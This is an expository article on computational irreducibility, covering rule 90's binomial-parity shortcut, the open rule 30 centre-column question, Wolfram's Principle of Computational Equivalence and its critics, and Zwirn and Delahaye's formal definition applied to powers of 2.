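# Computational irreducibility and reducibility: why some systems can be predicted by a shortcut and others cannot

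## What it means to predict a process by a shortcut

A step-by-step process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome with substantially less computation than running the process itself. Some processes seem to have this property. A computationally reducible process has a shortcut, meaning a method that gives the state after n steps, or some feature of that state, with much less work than performing the n steps. For example, a formula gives the positions of two orbiting bodies at any future date without calculating their positions on the days in between. Physicists have not found a comparable shortcut for three bodies in general.

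The subject belongs to both the theory of computation and the philosophy of science, since it concerns how much anyone can predict even when the laws are exact and fully known. The physicist Stephen Wolfram began writing about irreducibility in the early 1980s, and he writes in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) that he suspects it is very common. Much of the discussion since the 1980s has concerned a family of toy systems simple enough to run by hand.

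### Elementary cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is an endless row of cells, each black or white. All the cells update at once at every step, and each cell's new colour depends only on the old colours of the cell and its left and right neighbours. Three cells with two possible colours each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so a rule is a table with eight entries. Each entry is either black or white, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

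Wolfram introduced the standard numbering of these rules in 1983. Write black as 1 and white as 0, list the combinations from 111 down to 000, and read the eight results as one binary number:

| Old colours (left, centre, right) | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre colour, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New centre colour, rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
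| New centre colour, rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The binary digits 00011110 stand for 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30, so anyone who has the rule number can rebuild the whole table. In what follows, the starting row is white except for one black cell at position 0.

### Rule 90, which has a shortcut

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and otherwise becomes white. If black is 1 and white is 0, a cell's new value is the sum of its neighbours' old values modulo 2 (0 if the sum is even, 1 if it is odd). Starting from a single black cell at position 0, the black cells after one step are at −1 and 1. After two steps they are at −2 and 2, because the middle cell had two black neighbours and stayed white. They are at −3, −1, 1 and 3 after three steps, at −4 and 4 after four, and at −5, −3, 3 and 5 after five.

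Pascal's triangle is also built by adding neighbours in pairs, since each number is the sum of the two above it. Rule 90 does the same addition but keeps only the parity. The triangle's entry for position x after t steps counts the walks that start at position 0, move one place left or right at each step, and end at x. A walk with k moves to the right and t − k to the left ends at 2k − t, so it reaches x when k = (t + x)/2. The number of such walks is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), the number of ways to choose which k of the t moves go right. If t + x is odd, no walk reaches x and the cell is white. Otherwise the cell is black exactly when C(t, k) is odd, which is the formula in Wolfram's note *Pascal's triangle and rule 90*.

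For row 5, the coefficients C(5, 0) to C(5, 5) are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1. The odd ones have k = 0, 1, 4 and 5, which puts black cells at −5, −3, 3 and 5, as before.

Computing the full binomial coefficient is a poor shortcut, because for t = 1,000,000 it can have about 300,000 digits. But we can find its parity without computing it. If we write k and t − k in binary, one above the other, C(t, k) is odd exactly when no column has a 1 in both. For t = 5 and k = 1, k is 001 and t − k is 100. They share no 1, so the cell is black. For k = 2, they are 010 and 011. Both have a 1 in the middle column, so the cell is white.

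Row t of the pattern consists of the coefficients of (1/z + z)ᵗ, modulo 2. Squaring 1/z + z gives 1/z² + 2 + z², and modulo 2 the middle term disappears. The same happens at every further squaring, so when t is a power of two only the two outermost terms remain. Since 5 = 4 + 1, row 5 is the product of (1/z⁴ + z⁴) and (1/z + z), and its terms lie at −4 − 1, −4 + 1, 4 − 1 and 4 + 1. In general, the black cells of row t lie at the positions given by adding or subtracting each of the powers of two that make up t. The powers with a plus sign add up to k and those with a minus sign add up to t − k, which is why k and t − k never share a 1 in binary.

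Take t = 1,000,000. This number has twenty binary digits, so about twenty digit comparisons are enough to find the colour of any cell in the row. Seven of the digits are 1s, so the row has 2⁷ = 128 black cells among some two million, and the closest to the centre is 48,576 places away from it. A simulation has to compute every row up to the millionth. The pattern can be 3 cells wide after one step, 5 after two and 2t + 1 after t, and these widths add up to t² + 2t, or about a trillion cell updates for the millionth row. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) uses essentially this count to measure the computation needed to run an elementary automaton.

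### Rule 30, for which nobody has found one

If p, q and r are the old colours of the three cells from left to right, with 1 for black and 0 for white, Rule 30 sets the new colour to p XOR (q OR r), which equals p + q + r + qr modulo 2. The new cell is black if the left cell was black and the other two were white, or if the left cell was white and at least one of the others was black. Starting from one black cell, the first rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The pattern develops stripes along its left side, but much of the rest, including the centre column, looks random.

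No formula for that column comparable to the digit test is known, although rule 30 looks only slightly different from rule 90 algebraically. Removing the single term qr from rule 30 leaves rule 150, which adds up all three cells and has a complete theory. For example, the nth cell of the column next to the centre in rule 150 (counting the starting row as the first) is black when the binary form of n ends in an odd number of zeros. Because a sum of sums is still a sum, many steps of rule 90 or rule 150 amount to a plain sum over the starting cells. The term qr prevents this in rule 30, because repeated steps create products of products. Wolfram reports that the resulting expressions only get more complicated, with no sign of a simplification that would save work.

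A programmer who wants only the centre cell of row n can roughly halve the work by ignoring cells too far out to affect it. Natal and Al-saadi (2024), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, save more, for any one-dimensional automaton. They compose the rule with itself k times, so that one look-up on a block of 2k + 1 cells covers k steps and the run needs only every kth row. But the look-up table has 2²ᵏ⁺¹ entries. Beyond a k of about log n, building it takes more work than it saves, so the total falls from about n² to about n²/log n. The practical gain is smaller still. For rule 30, they estimate that a 27-step table would fill 4.5 petabytes and would overtake ordinary optimised code after some sixty years of running. Saving a factor of log n is hardly "much less work", and it is consistent with Wolfram's remark that he knows of no method whose work grows like n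 to any power below 2.

Formulas also exist for parts of the rule 30 pattern. Each diagonal line of cells parallel to the right edge repeats with a fixed period, and Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, derives digit tests for such diagonals. Seven places in from the edge, the cell in row n is the parity of C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16), which is as quick to evaluate as anything in rule 90. These formulas don't help with the centre. The centre cell of row n lies n places in from the edge, so each row puts it on a new diagonal and requires constructing a new formula. Nersissian notes that the existence of a description puts no bound on the work of finding it.

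In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about Rule 30. The third is whether the centre column has a shortcut, or whether finding its nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. The question was still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a page by Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, a project that works on the prizes.

### Counting the work

Running time is the number of elementary steps an algorithm takes, as a function of the size of its input. The notation O(n²) means "at most some constant times n², once n is large enough". It ignores the constant because a faster computer would change it. The design of the machine matters a little more. In an example from Zwirn and Delahaye, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, checks whether a string of length l reads the same backwards. This takes about l² steps if the machine has one tape to write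 on and about l steps if it has two. A one-tape machine never needs more than about the square of the number of steps a machine with more tapes takes, and that difference is small compared with the gap between twenty steps and a trillion.

Asking for a colour after t steps requires supplying t, which takes only about log₂ t binary digits to write (twenty for a million, thirty for a billion). A method that takes t steps therefore takes a number of steps exponential in the length of the input. Each extra digit doubles t, which quadruples the work of a full simulation but adds only one comparison to the rule 90 test. Going from row one million to row one billion multiplies the simulation work by a million and adds ten comparisons to the test.

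Shortcuts of this size also occur in ordinary arithmetic. One way to find the last digit of 3ᵗ is to start with 3 and multiply by 3 again t − 1 times. A faster way is to square repeatedly, which gives 3, 3², 3⁴, 3⁸ and so on, and then multiply together the powers whose product is 3ᵗ. This takes only about log t multiplications, and only the last digit of each product needs to be kept. Wolfram points out that this works because multiplication is associative (the grouping of the factors makes no difference), and that no similar property is apparent in rule 30.

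How much a shortcut can save also depends on what one asks for. Anyone who wants the whole of row t must write out up to 2t + 1 cells, so no method can do that for rule 90 in twenty steps. Zwirn and Delahaye work with whole rows, and for them the rule 90 shortcut brings the time down from about n² to about n. And a shortcut has to be one program that works for every t. For any single t there is always a silly program that prints the stored answer, so the speed of a method on one case means nothing. (An exact definition needs still more care.)

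### Universal systems and the halting problem

A Turing machine consists of a finite table of instructions and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can reproduce the run of any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine and its input. More generally, a system is universal if it can carry out any computation when given a suitable starting state. An ordinary laptop would be universal if its memory were unlimited. In a 2004 paper, Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal by using the localised structures that move through its pattern to simulate a system already known to be universal. Rule 30 shows no such structures. Wolfram expects it to be universal too, but nobody has proved it.

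Some yes-or-no questions about universal systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for all inputs. The classic example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose some program H always answered this correctly. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if H answers "stops" and stopping if H answers "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H answered, so H is wrong about D. H therefore cannot exist, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

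Because rule 110 can imitate any machine, no algorithm can tell, for every starting row, whether certain patterns will ever appear. This universality guarantees that some starting rows encode hard computations. But as Wolfram concedes, it does not establish whether a particular start, such as a single black cell, is hard to predict, or how long a given result takes to compute. It therefore does not directly rule out shortcuts for rule 110.

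### Chaos, undecidability and randomness

A process can be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the amount of computation required. In a chaotic system such as the weather, almost identical starting states lead to very different outcomes, so forecasts based on approximate measurements eventually fail. Irreducibility is a problem even for someone who knows the starting state exactly, as Wolfram stresses in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). Rule 30, for example, starts from a single black cell, so there is no measurement error.

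Rule 90 can be predicted by a shortcut even though a small error in the starting row spreads as fast as anything can in such a system. If two runs start from rows that differ in one cell, the cells in which they later differ form the pattern that grows from a single black cell, because the rule only adds. After a million steps the rows differ in 128 places, some as far as a million cells from the original change. The formula still gives each cell in about twenty comparisons per black cell in the starting row.

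Undecidability is in one respect a much stronger limit on prediction than irreducibility. If a question is undecidable, no algorithm answers it correctly for all inputs, however long it runs. The colour of a rule 30 cell after t steps is decidable for every t, because one can run the rule for t steps. The state of an irreducible process after t steps can always be found this way, but not much faster by any other method. The two ideas are related when a question asks what eventually happens, with no limit on the number of steps. If the only way to find out is to run the process, one may never learn the answer.

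No rule fixes the next result in a sequence of fair coin tosses. The centre column of rule 30 also looks random, and Wolfram has run many statistical tests on it without finding a significant deviation from randomness. For years his company's software used rule 30 to generate random numbers. But the rule determines every cell. Under a common definition, which Zwirn and Delahaye set out, a string is random if no program much shorter than the string can produce it. By that definition the first billion cells are about as far from random as a string can be, because a one-line program can print them all.

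Wolfram uses rule 30 to argue that a short description of a system makes it reducible only when a short computation leads from the description to the feature one wants to know. Rules 90 and 30 have descriptions of the same length, eight binary digits for the rule and one black cell for the starting row. A short computation gives any cell of the millionth row of rule 90, but for rule 30 the best known general method is, to within a logarithmic factor, no faster than running the rule.

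## Wolfram's view that shortcuts are the exception

Wolfram recalls in *A New Kind of Science and the Future of Mathematics* that in 1981 he assumed a simple rule with a simple starting state would always behave simply, but rule 30 did not. He spent a huge amount of time looking for a procedure that would give the colour of each cell directly, and he writes that his lack of progress first led him to consider that there might not be one. By 1984 he had explicitly formulated the concept of computational irreducibility.

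Others had met the same difficulty before Wolfram. Isaac Newton wrote in 1684 that working out the motions of many planets by easy calculation was probably beyond any human mind, and in the 1950s and 1960s forecasters often discussed whether a computer could predict the weather faster than it happened. According to the historical notes in Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*, people generally blamed the difficulty on inadequate models, poor measurements or a lack of cleverness. Logicians had discovered universality and undecidability in the 1930s, but natural scientists saw no connection with their own work.

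### The argument of 1985

Wolfram made that connection in a short paper, *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). Physical theories treat a process as a computation that turns initial data into later data by a fixed rule, and computers are themselves physical systems. Simulating every step shows what a system does, but Wolfram argues that a shortcut requires a predictor whose computations are more sophisticated than the system's.

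The predictor must also be a physical computer, and Wolfram expects a universal computer to be as powerful as any physical system can be. This assumes that space has finitely many dimensions, that a finite region holds a finite amount of information, and that information travels at a finite rate. If the system under study is itself a universal computer, the predictor has no advantage over it, and a computer can find out its own future behavior only by running through the steps.

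In 1985 Wolfram asserted that last step without deriving it, but he gives a reason in *A New Kind of Science*. A universal system can emulate any other system, including one that predicts its behaviour, so a predictor that was always faster than the universal system would have to be faster than itself. The method used for the halting problem makes the contradiction easier to see. Suppose a universal computer has an output cell, and a predictor P, given any starting state and any number t, finds the colour of that cell after t steps in far fewer than t steps. Some starting state makes the computer run P on that same state and that t, set the output cell to the opposite colour from P's answer, and then leave the cell alone. If P is fast enough, the computer sets the cell before step t, so P's answer is wrong.

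The argument rules out the predictor P only if P is fast enough, because the universal computer may need many steps to imitate one of P's. Wolfram allows the imitation of a t-step computation to take polynomially many steps in t. If it takes t² steps, the argument rules out a predictor that needs only about log t steps, like the digit test for rule 90, but not one that needs t^0.6. It also applies only to predictors that work for every starting state, so it doesn't rule out one that works for a single state.

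Wolfram thought a system could be irreducible without being universal. A system that cannot perform some computations may still have no shortcut for the ones it does perform, and he expected this of most chaotic automata. He named electric circuits, gases of hard spheres with obstacles, and networks of chemical reactions as physical systems in which people know how to build universal computers. He conceded that these constructions are arcane, and that hard-to-predict behaviour would be rare if it occurred only in them. His thesis was that such behaviour is common, but his support for it was fairly thin. He noted that in practice researchers study many systems only by simulation or exhaustive search, and know few shortcuts for them.

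### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

By 2002 Wolfram had extended the thesis into a general principle that almost all processes that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication. He counts any process that follows definite rules as a computation, whether it involves cells on a grid, molecules or a brain. He holds that there is a highest level of sophistication, that universal systems reach it, and that nearly all other systems do too unless their behaviour is obviously simple. In practice "obviously simple" means repetitive or nested (made of smaller copies of itself, like the rule 90 pattern).

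Irreducibility then follows by much the same argument as in 1985. Wolfram notes that scientists have always assumed, usually without saying so, that the mathematics they use for prediction is far more sophisticated than the systems it describes. If the principle is true, a mathematician with a computer is only as sophisticated as rule 30 and has no general way to predict its behavior faster than by running it. The principle covers rule 30, which Wolfram had grouped in 1985 with automata that might not be universal. It also covers runs from typical simple starting states, which the argument about universal systems does not.

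However, two systems that can compute the same things may take different amounts of time, as repeated multiplication and repeated squaring do for powers of 3. So even if rule 30 is universal, there may be a faster way to produce its centre column. Irreducibility follows from "equivalent sophistication" only if the term covers speed as well as what a system can compute, and the book does not define it precisely enough to tell whether it does.

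Wolfram describes the principle as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition. The definitional part makes it hard to test. If people can reclassify a complicated pattern as simple once someone finds a shortcut for it, no counterexample is possible, so "obviously simple" has to describe how the pattern looks before anyone finds a shortcut. In an essay fifteen years after the book, Wolfram acknowledged that the principle "might not be true" and gave an example of how it could fail: rule 30 might perform a fundamentally simpler computation than the air in a hurricane.

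### The survey of rules and the four classes

Much of the evidence for the principle comes from running every rule of some simple kind and looking at the results. Wolfram ran all 256 elementary cellular automata for thirty steps from one black cell. Only 88 of them are essentially different, since the others swap left with right or black with white. He found that the pattern stays a fixed size in about two-thirds of the 256. Most of the rest grow in a purely repetitive way, and about 14% of all the rules do something more complicated. Of these, 24 give nested patterns, and he counts ten that look random in the chapter *The World of Simple Programs*. Rule 110 produces a mixture of regular and irregular parts.

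Larger families gave similar results. According to Wolfram, about 85% of the three-colour automata in which a cell's new colour depends only on the total of the three old ones are quite regular. Wolfram found no complex behaviour in the 65,536 simplest mobile automata, which update one active cell at a time. The survey is good evidence that very simple rules can produce patterns that look complex, but it does not show whether those patterns have shortcuts, because Wolfram sorted them by eye.

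He had also sorted automata in the 1980s by what they usually do from a random starting row, which gave four classes:

| Class | Usual behaviour from a random row | Example | Wolfram's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All cells end up the same colour | Rule 0 | A shortcut |
| 2 | Small separate structures stay fixed or repeat | Rule 4 | A shortcut |
| 3 | The pattern goes on looking random | Rules 30 and 90 | Usually no shortcut |
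| 4 | Localised structures move about and collide | Rule 110 | Universal, so no shortcut |

The 1985 paper relates the classes to prediction by how far information spreads. In classes 1 and 2, a cell's colour depends on a few nearby starting cells, however long the run. In classes 3 and 4, it can depend on a stretch of the starting row that grows with the number of steps, and just reading that stretch takes a long time. A shortcut may still exist even when there is a lot to read. Rule 90 has one, although it belongs to class 3 because it looks random from a random start, so membership of class 3 is weak evidence of irreducibility.

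### Rule 110

The strongest result in the book is the universality of rule 110. By the early 1970s researchers knew of universal automata with 18 colours, and in the late 1980s someone found one with seven, whose rule table still had 343 entries. By the mid-1980s Wolfram suspected that a rule with two colours and eight entries might be universal. Cook, his research assistant, proved that rule 110 is universal while Wolfram was writing the book.

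Cook made rule 110 simulate a machine called a cyclic tag system. It has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of words, which it uses in rotation, one per step. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current word to the end. For example, with the words 11 and 0 and the starting string 1, the string becomes 11, then 10, then 011, then 11, then 111. In rule 110 the string and the words are groups of localised structures with different spacings between them, and their collisions do the deleting and adding. The starting row is elaborate because, according to the encyclopedia article *Rule 110*, the words have to keep arriving for as long as the computation runs, so the row contains them as a pattern repeated without end.

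Cook's result shows that a system with an extremely simple rule can be universal. Wolfram takes it as a reason to think that all class 4 automata are universal, and that the threshold for universality is very low. He later guessed that a particular Turing machine with two states and three symbols is universal. In 2007 he offered a prize for settling the question, and within months a student, Alex Smith, proved that it is. It is the simplest possible universal Turing machine. But these are two confirmed cases, and the principle covers almost everything that looks complex. Wolfram notes that, among the 256 elementary rules, only rule 110 and three simple transformations of it have been proved universal.

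### The failure to find regularities in rule 30

The evidence that rule 30 has no shortcut is that attempts to find one have failed. Wolfram reports that its centre column has gone through essentially every statistical test of randomness anyone has proposed. These tests check, for example, how often each block of symbols occurs, how long the gaps between repeats are, and whether "poker hands" of symbols turn up at the expected rate. Some people told him they had found deviations, but further checks showed a mistake each time. The first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white ones. This difference of about 50,000 is ordinary for a billion fair coin tosses, where the typical difference is about 32,000. Wolfram also found every possible block of up to 22 cells within the first 59 million cells, and his attempts to train a neural network to predict the column failed.

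Cryptographers have had more success. In 1985 Wolfram proposed encrypting messages with a column of rule 30, using the starting row as the secret key. He writes that Richard Feynman and his son Carl were among those who tried and failed to break the scheme, but that Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach published an attack in 1991. The attack runs the rule sideways. Since the new colour is p XOR (q OR r), anyone who knows the new colour, q and r can work out p, the colour of the left-hand cell, so two neighbouring columns determine everything to their left. A single column also leaves fairly few possibilities for its neighbour. The attack recovers the starting row from the column but does not predict the column any faster, so it does not refute irreducibility. It does show that a sequence can pass the statistical tests and still have a regularity that someone can exploit.

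Compression programs also fail to shorten the column, which rules out the kinds of regularity they detect, most of which are forms of repetition. The column still has a short description, since a one-line program prints it, but compression programs don't find that program.

### From a universal rule to a single run

The weakest step in Wolfram's argument goes from the claim that a system can compute anything to the claim that a particular run from a simple start has no shortcut. Rule 110 is universal, but an all-white row stays white forever under it, which can be predicted without running the rule. Wolfram concedes that universality does not settle what happens from a single black cell, and he uses the Principle of Computational Equivalence to justify the step. So for rule 30 started from one black cell, the case he cares most about, only a hypothesis supports irreducibility.

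The proven results about this run fall far short of Wolfram's view. If the centre column eventually repeated, dividing n by the period and looking up the remainder would be an easy shortcut. Nobody has proved that the column never repeats, although Erica Jen showed in 1986 that at most one column of the pattern can do so. Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column settles permanently on one colour if the run starts from any finite, non-zero number of black cells. It is still unknown whether a column can end up alternating with period two.

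A system can also look random for a long time before it settles into a simple pattern. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks quite random for about 250 steps and then stays the same for at least the next million. He strongly suspects that nothing like this happens in rule 30, but says he cannot rule it out.

He considers other ways in which a complex-looking system might fall short. Rule 30, for example, might be too random to harness as a computer. Logicians in the 1950s also constructed systems with undecidable outcomes whose output is too restricted to make them universal. Wolfram replies that in all the known examples almost every other part of the system's behaviour is universal. This reply is reasonable for those examples, which all have very intricate rules, but it does not settle the matter for rule 30. There might also be some regularity beyond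 repetition and nesting that people are bad at seeing. Wolfram says he at first assumed there was one, but gradually abandoned the idea after years of trying more systems and more methods of analysis.

### The exceptions Wolfram concedes

Some systems do look complex and have shortcuts. Wolfram reports finding one class of them, and strongly suspects that such systems are very rare.

A system can look complex and still have a shortcut, as an example from Wolfram's 2019 article shows. The example lists the successive powers of 3 in base 6, one under the other: 1, 3, 13, 43, 213 and so on. Multiplying by 3 in base 6 never carries more than one place, so each new digit depends only on the old digit d in that place and the digit e to its right. The new digit is half of e, rounded down, plus 3 if d is odd. The table is therefore a cellular automaton with six colours, a simple rule and a one-cell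 start, and its pattern looks complex. But row n is 3ⁿ, which repeated squaring gives in about log n multiplications. For a digit near the right edge, only the last few digits of each product matter, and the saving is as large as for rule 90. For a digit in the middle of the row, the numbers have a length proportional to n, so fast multiplication reduces the work from about n² steps to a little more than n.

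Anyone who saw only the picture would probably have called this automaton irreducible, because the shortcut comes from a fact about multiplication that is not visible in the pattern. It is hard to judge how rare such cases are, because any whose structure is still undiscovered can't be counted. Wolfram's "very rare" is his impression from looking at a great many systems, and he offers no count or proof. A sceptic can reasonably reply that the sample is biased, because people find the shortcuts that existing mathematics makes easy to find.

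### Simple laws with slow consequences

If Wolfram is right, knowing a system's exact laws does not guarantee that anyone can quickly work out what it will do. He sees most of the great successes of theoretical science, such as the formula for a planet's orbit, as shortcuts that reduce computation. He suspects that scientists have tended to choose problems that allow such shortcuts, and have therefore underestimated how many problems do not.

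Wolfram suspects that the rules underlying complex behaviour are often extremely simple, as with the eight entries of rule 30. He thinks what is missing is an "easy theory", one that gives the behaviour without the work of following the rule. On this view, computer simulation is more than a convenience, because for many systems there is no formula that cleverer mathematicians could have found.

Wolfram's claim still allows a good deal of prediction. He ends the 1985 paper by noting that simpler computations may be able to answer some questions about irreducible systems. In rule 30, for instance, a cell's position is enough to tell whether it lies outside the growing triangle and must be white. In rule 110, Wolfram notes that one can skip ahead a limited number of steps when only a few localised structures are present and they are far apart. In 2002 he regarded such pockets of reducibility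 as superficial, though he later argued that there are infinitely many of them.

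## Attempts to define irreducibility exactly

Wolfram described computational irreducibility without formally defining it, and several reviewers of *A New Kind of Science* objected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Book Review* (2002) that the book's treatment of computation mostly restated existing ideas "without precise definitions or proofs, and with greater claims of significance". Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, already had exact notions of running time and a theorem showing that some problems have no fast solution. Aaronson thought the Principle of Computational Equivalence sounded like the field's conventional wisdom.

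Complexity theorists could state Wolfram's claim that rule 30 has no shortcut, but they could not prove it with existing theory. They had found no general way to prove that a particular problem, chosen because it is interesting in itself, has no fast method. Aaronson notes that they had struggled with such proofs for decades.

Aaronson also showed how much the exact wording of a claim can matter. Wolfram suspected that a very simple automaton is enough to make it extremely hard to decide whether any starting row leads to a given result. For rule 110 on a row of n cells, there are 2ⁿ possible rows and each leads to exactly one row t steps later. A final row picked at random therefore has one ancestor on average, and for most final rows an algorithm can work backwards and list all the ancestors quickly. The typical case is easy, though some cases may still be hard. Cook's proof did not settle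 those either, because his construction made rule 110 exponentially slower than the machine it imitates. (Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed that slowdown in 2006.)

Lawrence Gray (2003), in *A Mathematician Looks at Wolfram's New Kind of Science*, could not find a definitive statement of the principle in the book and had to piece one together. He also reports that rule 110, started from one black cell, settles into a predictable pattern after 2,780 steps. So a run of a universal rule can look complicated and still have a shortcut from some point on, and "rule 110 is irreducible" means little without specifying the starting rows.

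In *A Rare Blend of Monster Raving Egomania and Utter Batshit Insanity*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi complains that Wolfram gives no quantitative measure of complexity. He is openly hostile and discloses that Wolfram's company had threatened to sue him. He points to an existing measure, the length of the shortest program that prints an object, and says that passing the standard randomness tests only means this length is not too small. But the centre column of rule 30 passes these tests even though a one-line program can print it, and Wolfram was interested in how long such a program has to run.

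### Why "every step" is not a definition

Informally, a system is usually called irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to go through all n steps. No long computation is irreducible in this literal sense. According to a standard theorem that Zwirn and Delahaye cite, if a Turing machine takes f(n) steps, another can do the same computation in εf(n) + n steps, for any positive ε, however small. The second machine has a larger alphabet, in which one symbol stands for a whole block of the old symbols, so one of its steps can replace many steps of the first machine. A definition of irreducibility therefore has to ignore constant factors.

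Some methods save more than a constant factor. Looking up several steps of an automaton at once in a table saves a factor of about log n. Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm (1984), designed for the two-dimensional Game of Life, can save far more. In one dimension, a block of 2ᵏ cells determines the colours of its own middle half 2ᵏ⁻² steps later, because no influence from outside can reach the middle in that time. Hashlife stores each distinct block once, together with this result, and builds the results for long blocks from those for shorter ones. If the same blocks keep recurring, as they do under rule 90, it can jump ahead by huge numbers of steps. Long blocks hardly ever recur in a random-looking pattern like that of rule 30, so the gain there is small. Because the saving varies so much between runs, a definition of irreducibility must say which runs count and how large a saving counts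 as a shortcut.

A definition also cannot require a method to pass through exactly the same states as the process. Rule 135 is rule 30 with black and white exchanged. Someone could run rule 135 from a single white cell on a black background, then swap the colours in the last row to get the rule 30 row, without writing down any earlier row of rule 30. This method goes through different states but saves no work. Zwirn and Delahaye make the same point with a method that computes slightly wrong versions of all the states and corrects only the last one.

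Whether a method counts as a shortcut depends on how much work it takes, not on whether it can be written as a formula. In 1912 the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman published a series that gives the exact positions of three bodies under gravity at any time, except when their total angular momentum is zero. The series converges so slowly that, by a later estimate, matching the accuracy of astronomical observations would take about 10 to the power 8,000,000 terms. Simulating the motion step by step is far faster.

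### The definition of Zwirn and Delahaye

In 2011, Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye tried to define irreducibility in a way that handles such examples. They first considered and rejected several candidates. Under one, an automaton is irreducible if the shortest program for row n is always at least about as long as the shortest program for the number n. The idea was that the rows of such an automaton record how long it has been running. But an automaton that adds one black cell at each end at every step also meets this condition, and it is easy to predict.

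Two other candidate definitions used logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988. The logical depth of a string is roughly the time its shortest program takes to print it. A random string is shallow because its shortest program contains the string and copies it out. A string of a thousand zeros is also shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to print it, which is close to what Wolfram says about rule 30. Zwirn and Delahaye considered requiring each row to be deeper than the one before, and then requiring the depth of row n to reach the order of n² again and again.

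They rejected both versions for two reasons. If the process has only a yes-or-no output, like the colour of the centre cell, each output is a single digit, and no single digit is deep. Depth is also defined for one object at a time, so the shortest program can be different for each row, whereas a shortcut for the whole sequence has to be one program that works for every n.

Under another candidate definition, based only on speed, an automaton is irreducible if no machine that computes every row takes fewer than the order of n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye thought this left out the intuition that one has to follow roughly the same path as the process. Their final definition concerns that path and has three parts. Let f(n) be the state of the process after n steps.

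- An enumerating machine takes n and, on the way to f(n), produces f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1) on its tape, in that order. Let T(n) be the running time of the fastest such machine, ignoring constant factors.
- An approximating machine need only produce data r₁, r₂ and so on, in order, from which one fixed helper program can recover the earlier states. The time the helper takes to turn rᵢ into f(i) must become negligible compared with T(i)/i, the average cost of one step of the process.
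- The function f is irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) for all n is an approximating machine.

In other words, whatever method someone uses, nearly finished versions of all the earlier states must turn up along the way.

They then prove that no method of computing such a function is faster than enumeration by more than a constant factor. Let M be any machine that computes f. Since f is irreducible, M produces the data r₁, r₂ and so on. Build a second machine that runs M, pauses whenever one of these appears, uses the helper to write out the corresponding state, and then resumes. This second machine is an enumerating machine, so its running time is at least of the order of T(n). There are about n pauses, and the i-th takes negligible time compared with T(i)/i, so together they take a negligible part of T(n). M's own running time must therefore be at least of the order of T(n).

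The proof is short because the definition already assumes that every possible method passes near all the earlier states, and the rest is working out what that implies for speed. Proving that a given system meets the definition would require showing that every program that computes it passes near those states, which is at least as hard as proving that no fast program exists. The condition on speed is enough for someone who only wants to know whether prediction is possible.

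### Powers of 2 and factorials

Zwirn and Delahaye listed possible candidates for irreducibility but did not prove any system irreducible. Their candidates were 2ⁿ written in base 10, n!, the nth prime number, a simple chaotic equation called the logistic map, and rules 30 and 110. By their own theorem, the first two fail, or very nearly fail, to qualify as irreducible.

A cellular automaton with ten colours can double a decimal number, because each new digit depends only on the old digit and on whether the digit to its right is at least 5. This automaton closely resembles the base 6 automaton for powers of 3, for which Wolfram gave a shortcut. The number 2ⁿ has about 0.3n digits. An enumerating machine that reaches it by repeated doubling handles about 0.15n² digits in all, or about 150 billion for n = 1,000,000.

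Repeated squaring reaches 2 to the power 1,000,000 in about twenty squarings, the last of them on a number with 150,515 digits. With the multiplication method taught in schools, that last squaring takes about 23 billion digit multiplications and the whole calculation about 30 billion. This is only about a fifth of the work of enumeration, and it also grows like n². But the fastest known algorithms multiply two m-digit numbers in about m log m steps. Each squaring then takes less than half as many steps as the next, so the total is about n log n. For n = 1,000,000 that is a few million operations times a constant. Because n log n is far below n², the theorem implies that 2ⁿ is not irreducible, provided that every enumerating machine needs about n² steps.

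This proviso needs checking, because doubling shows only that n² steps are enough. Under the 2011 definition, the earlier values must appear on the tape but need not stay there, so a machine could write each power over the last one and save work wherever the digits agree. Zwirn and Delahaye allow such savings when they count n steps, not n², for enumerating rules that only move one black cell sideways. When a decimal number is doubled, a digit stays the same only if it is 0 and receives no carry or is 9 and receives one. If the digits of powers of 2 behave like random digits, this happens to about one digit in ten, and enumeration still takes about n² steps. The digits do appear to behave that way, but nobody has proved it, so under the 2011 definition the case against 2ⁿ being irreducible is very strong but incomplete.

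The base also matters. In binary, 2ⁿ is a 1 followed by n zeros, so a machine can enumerate the powers up to 2ⁿ by adding one zero at a time, which takes about as long as writing 2ⁿ directly.

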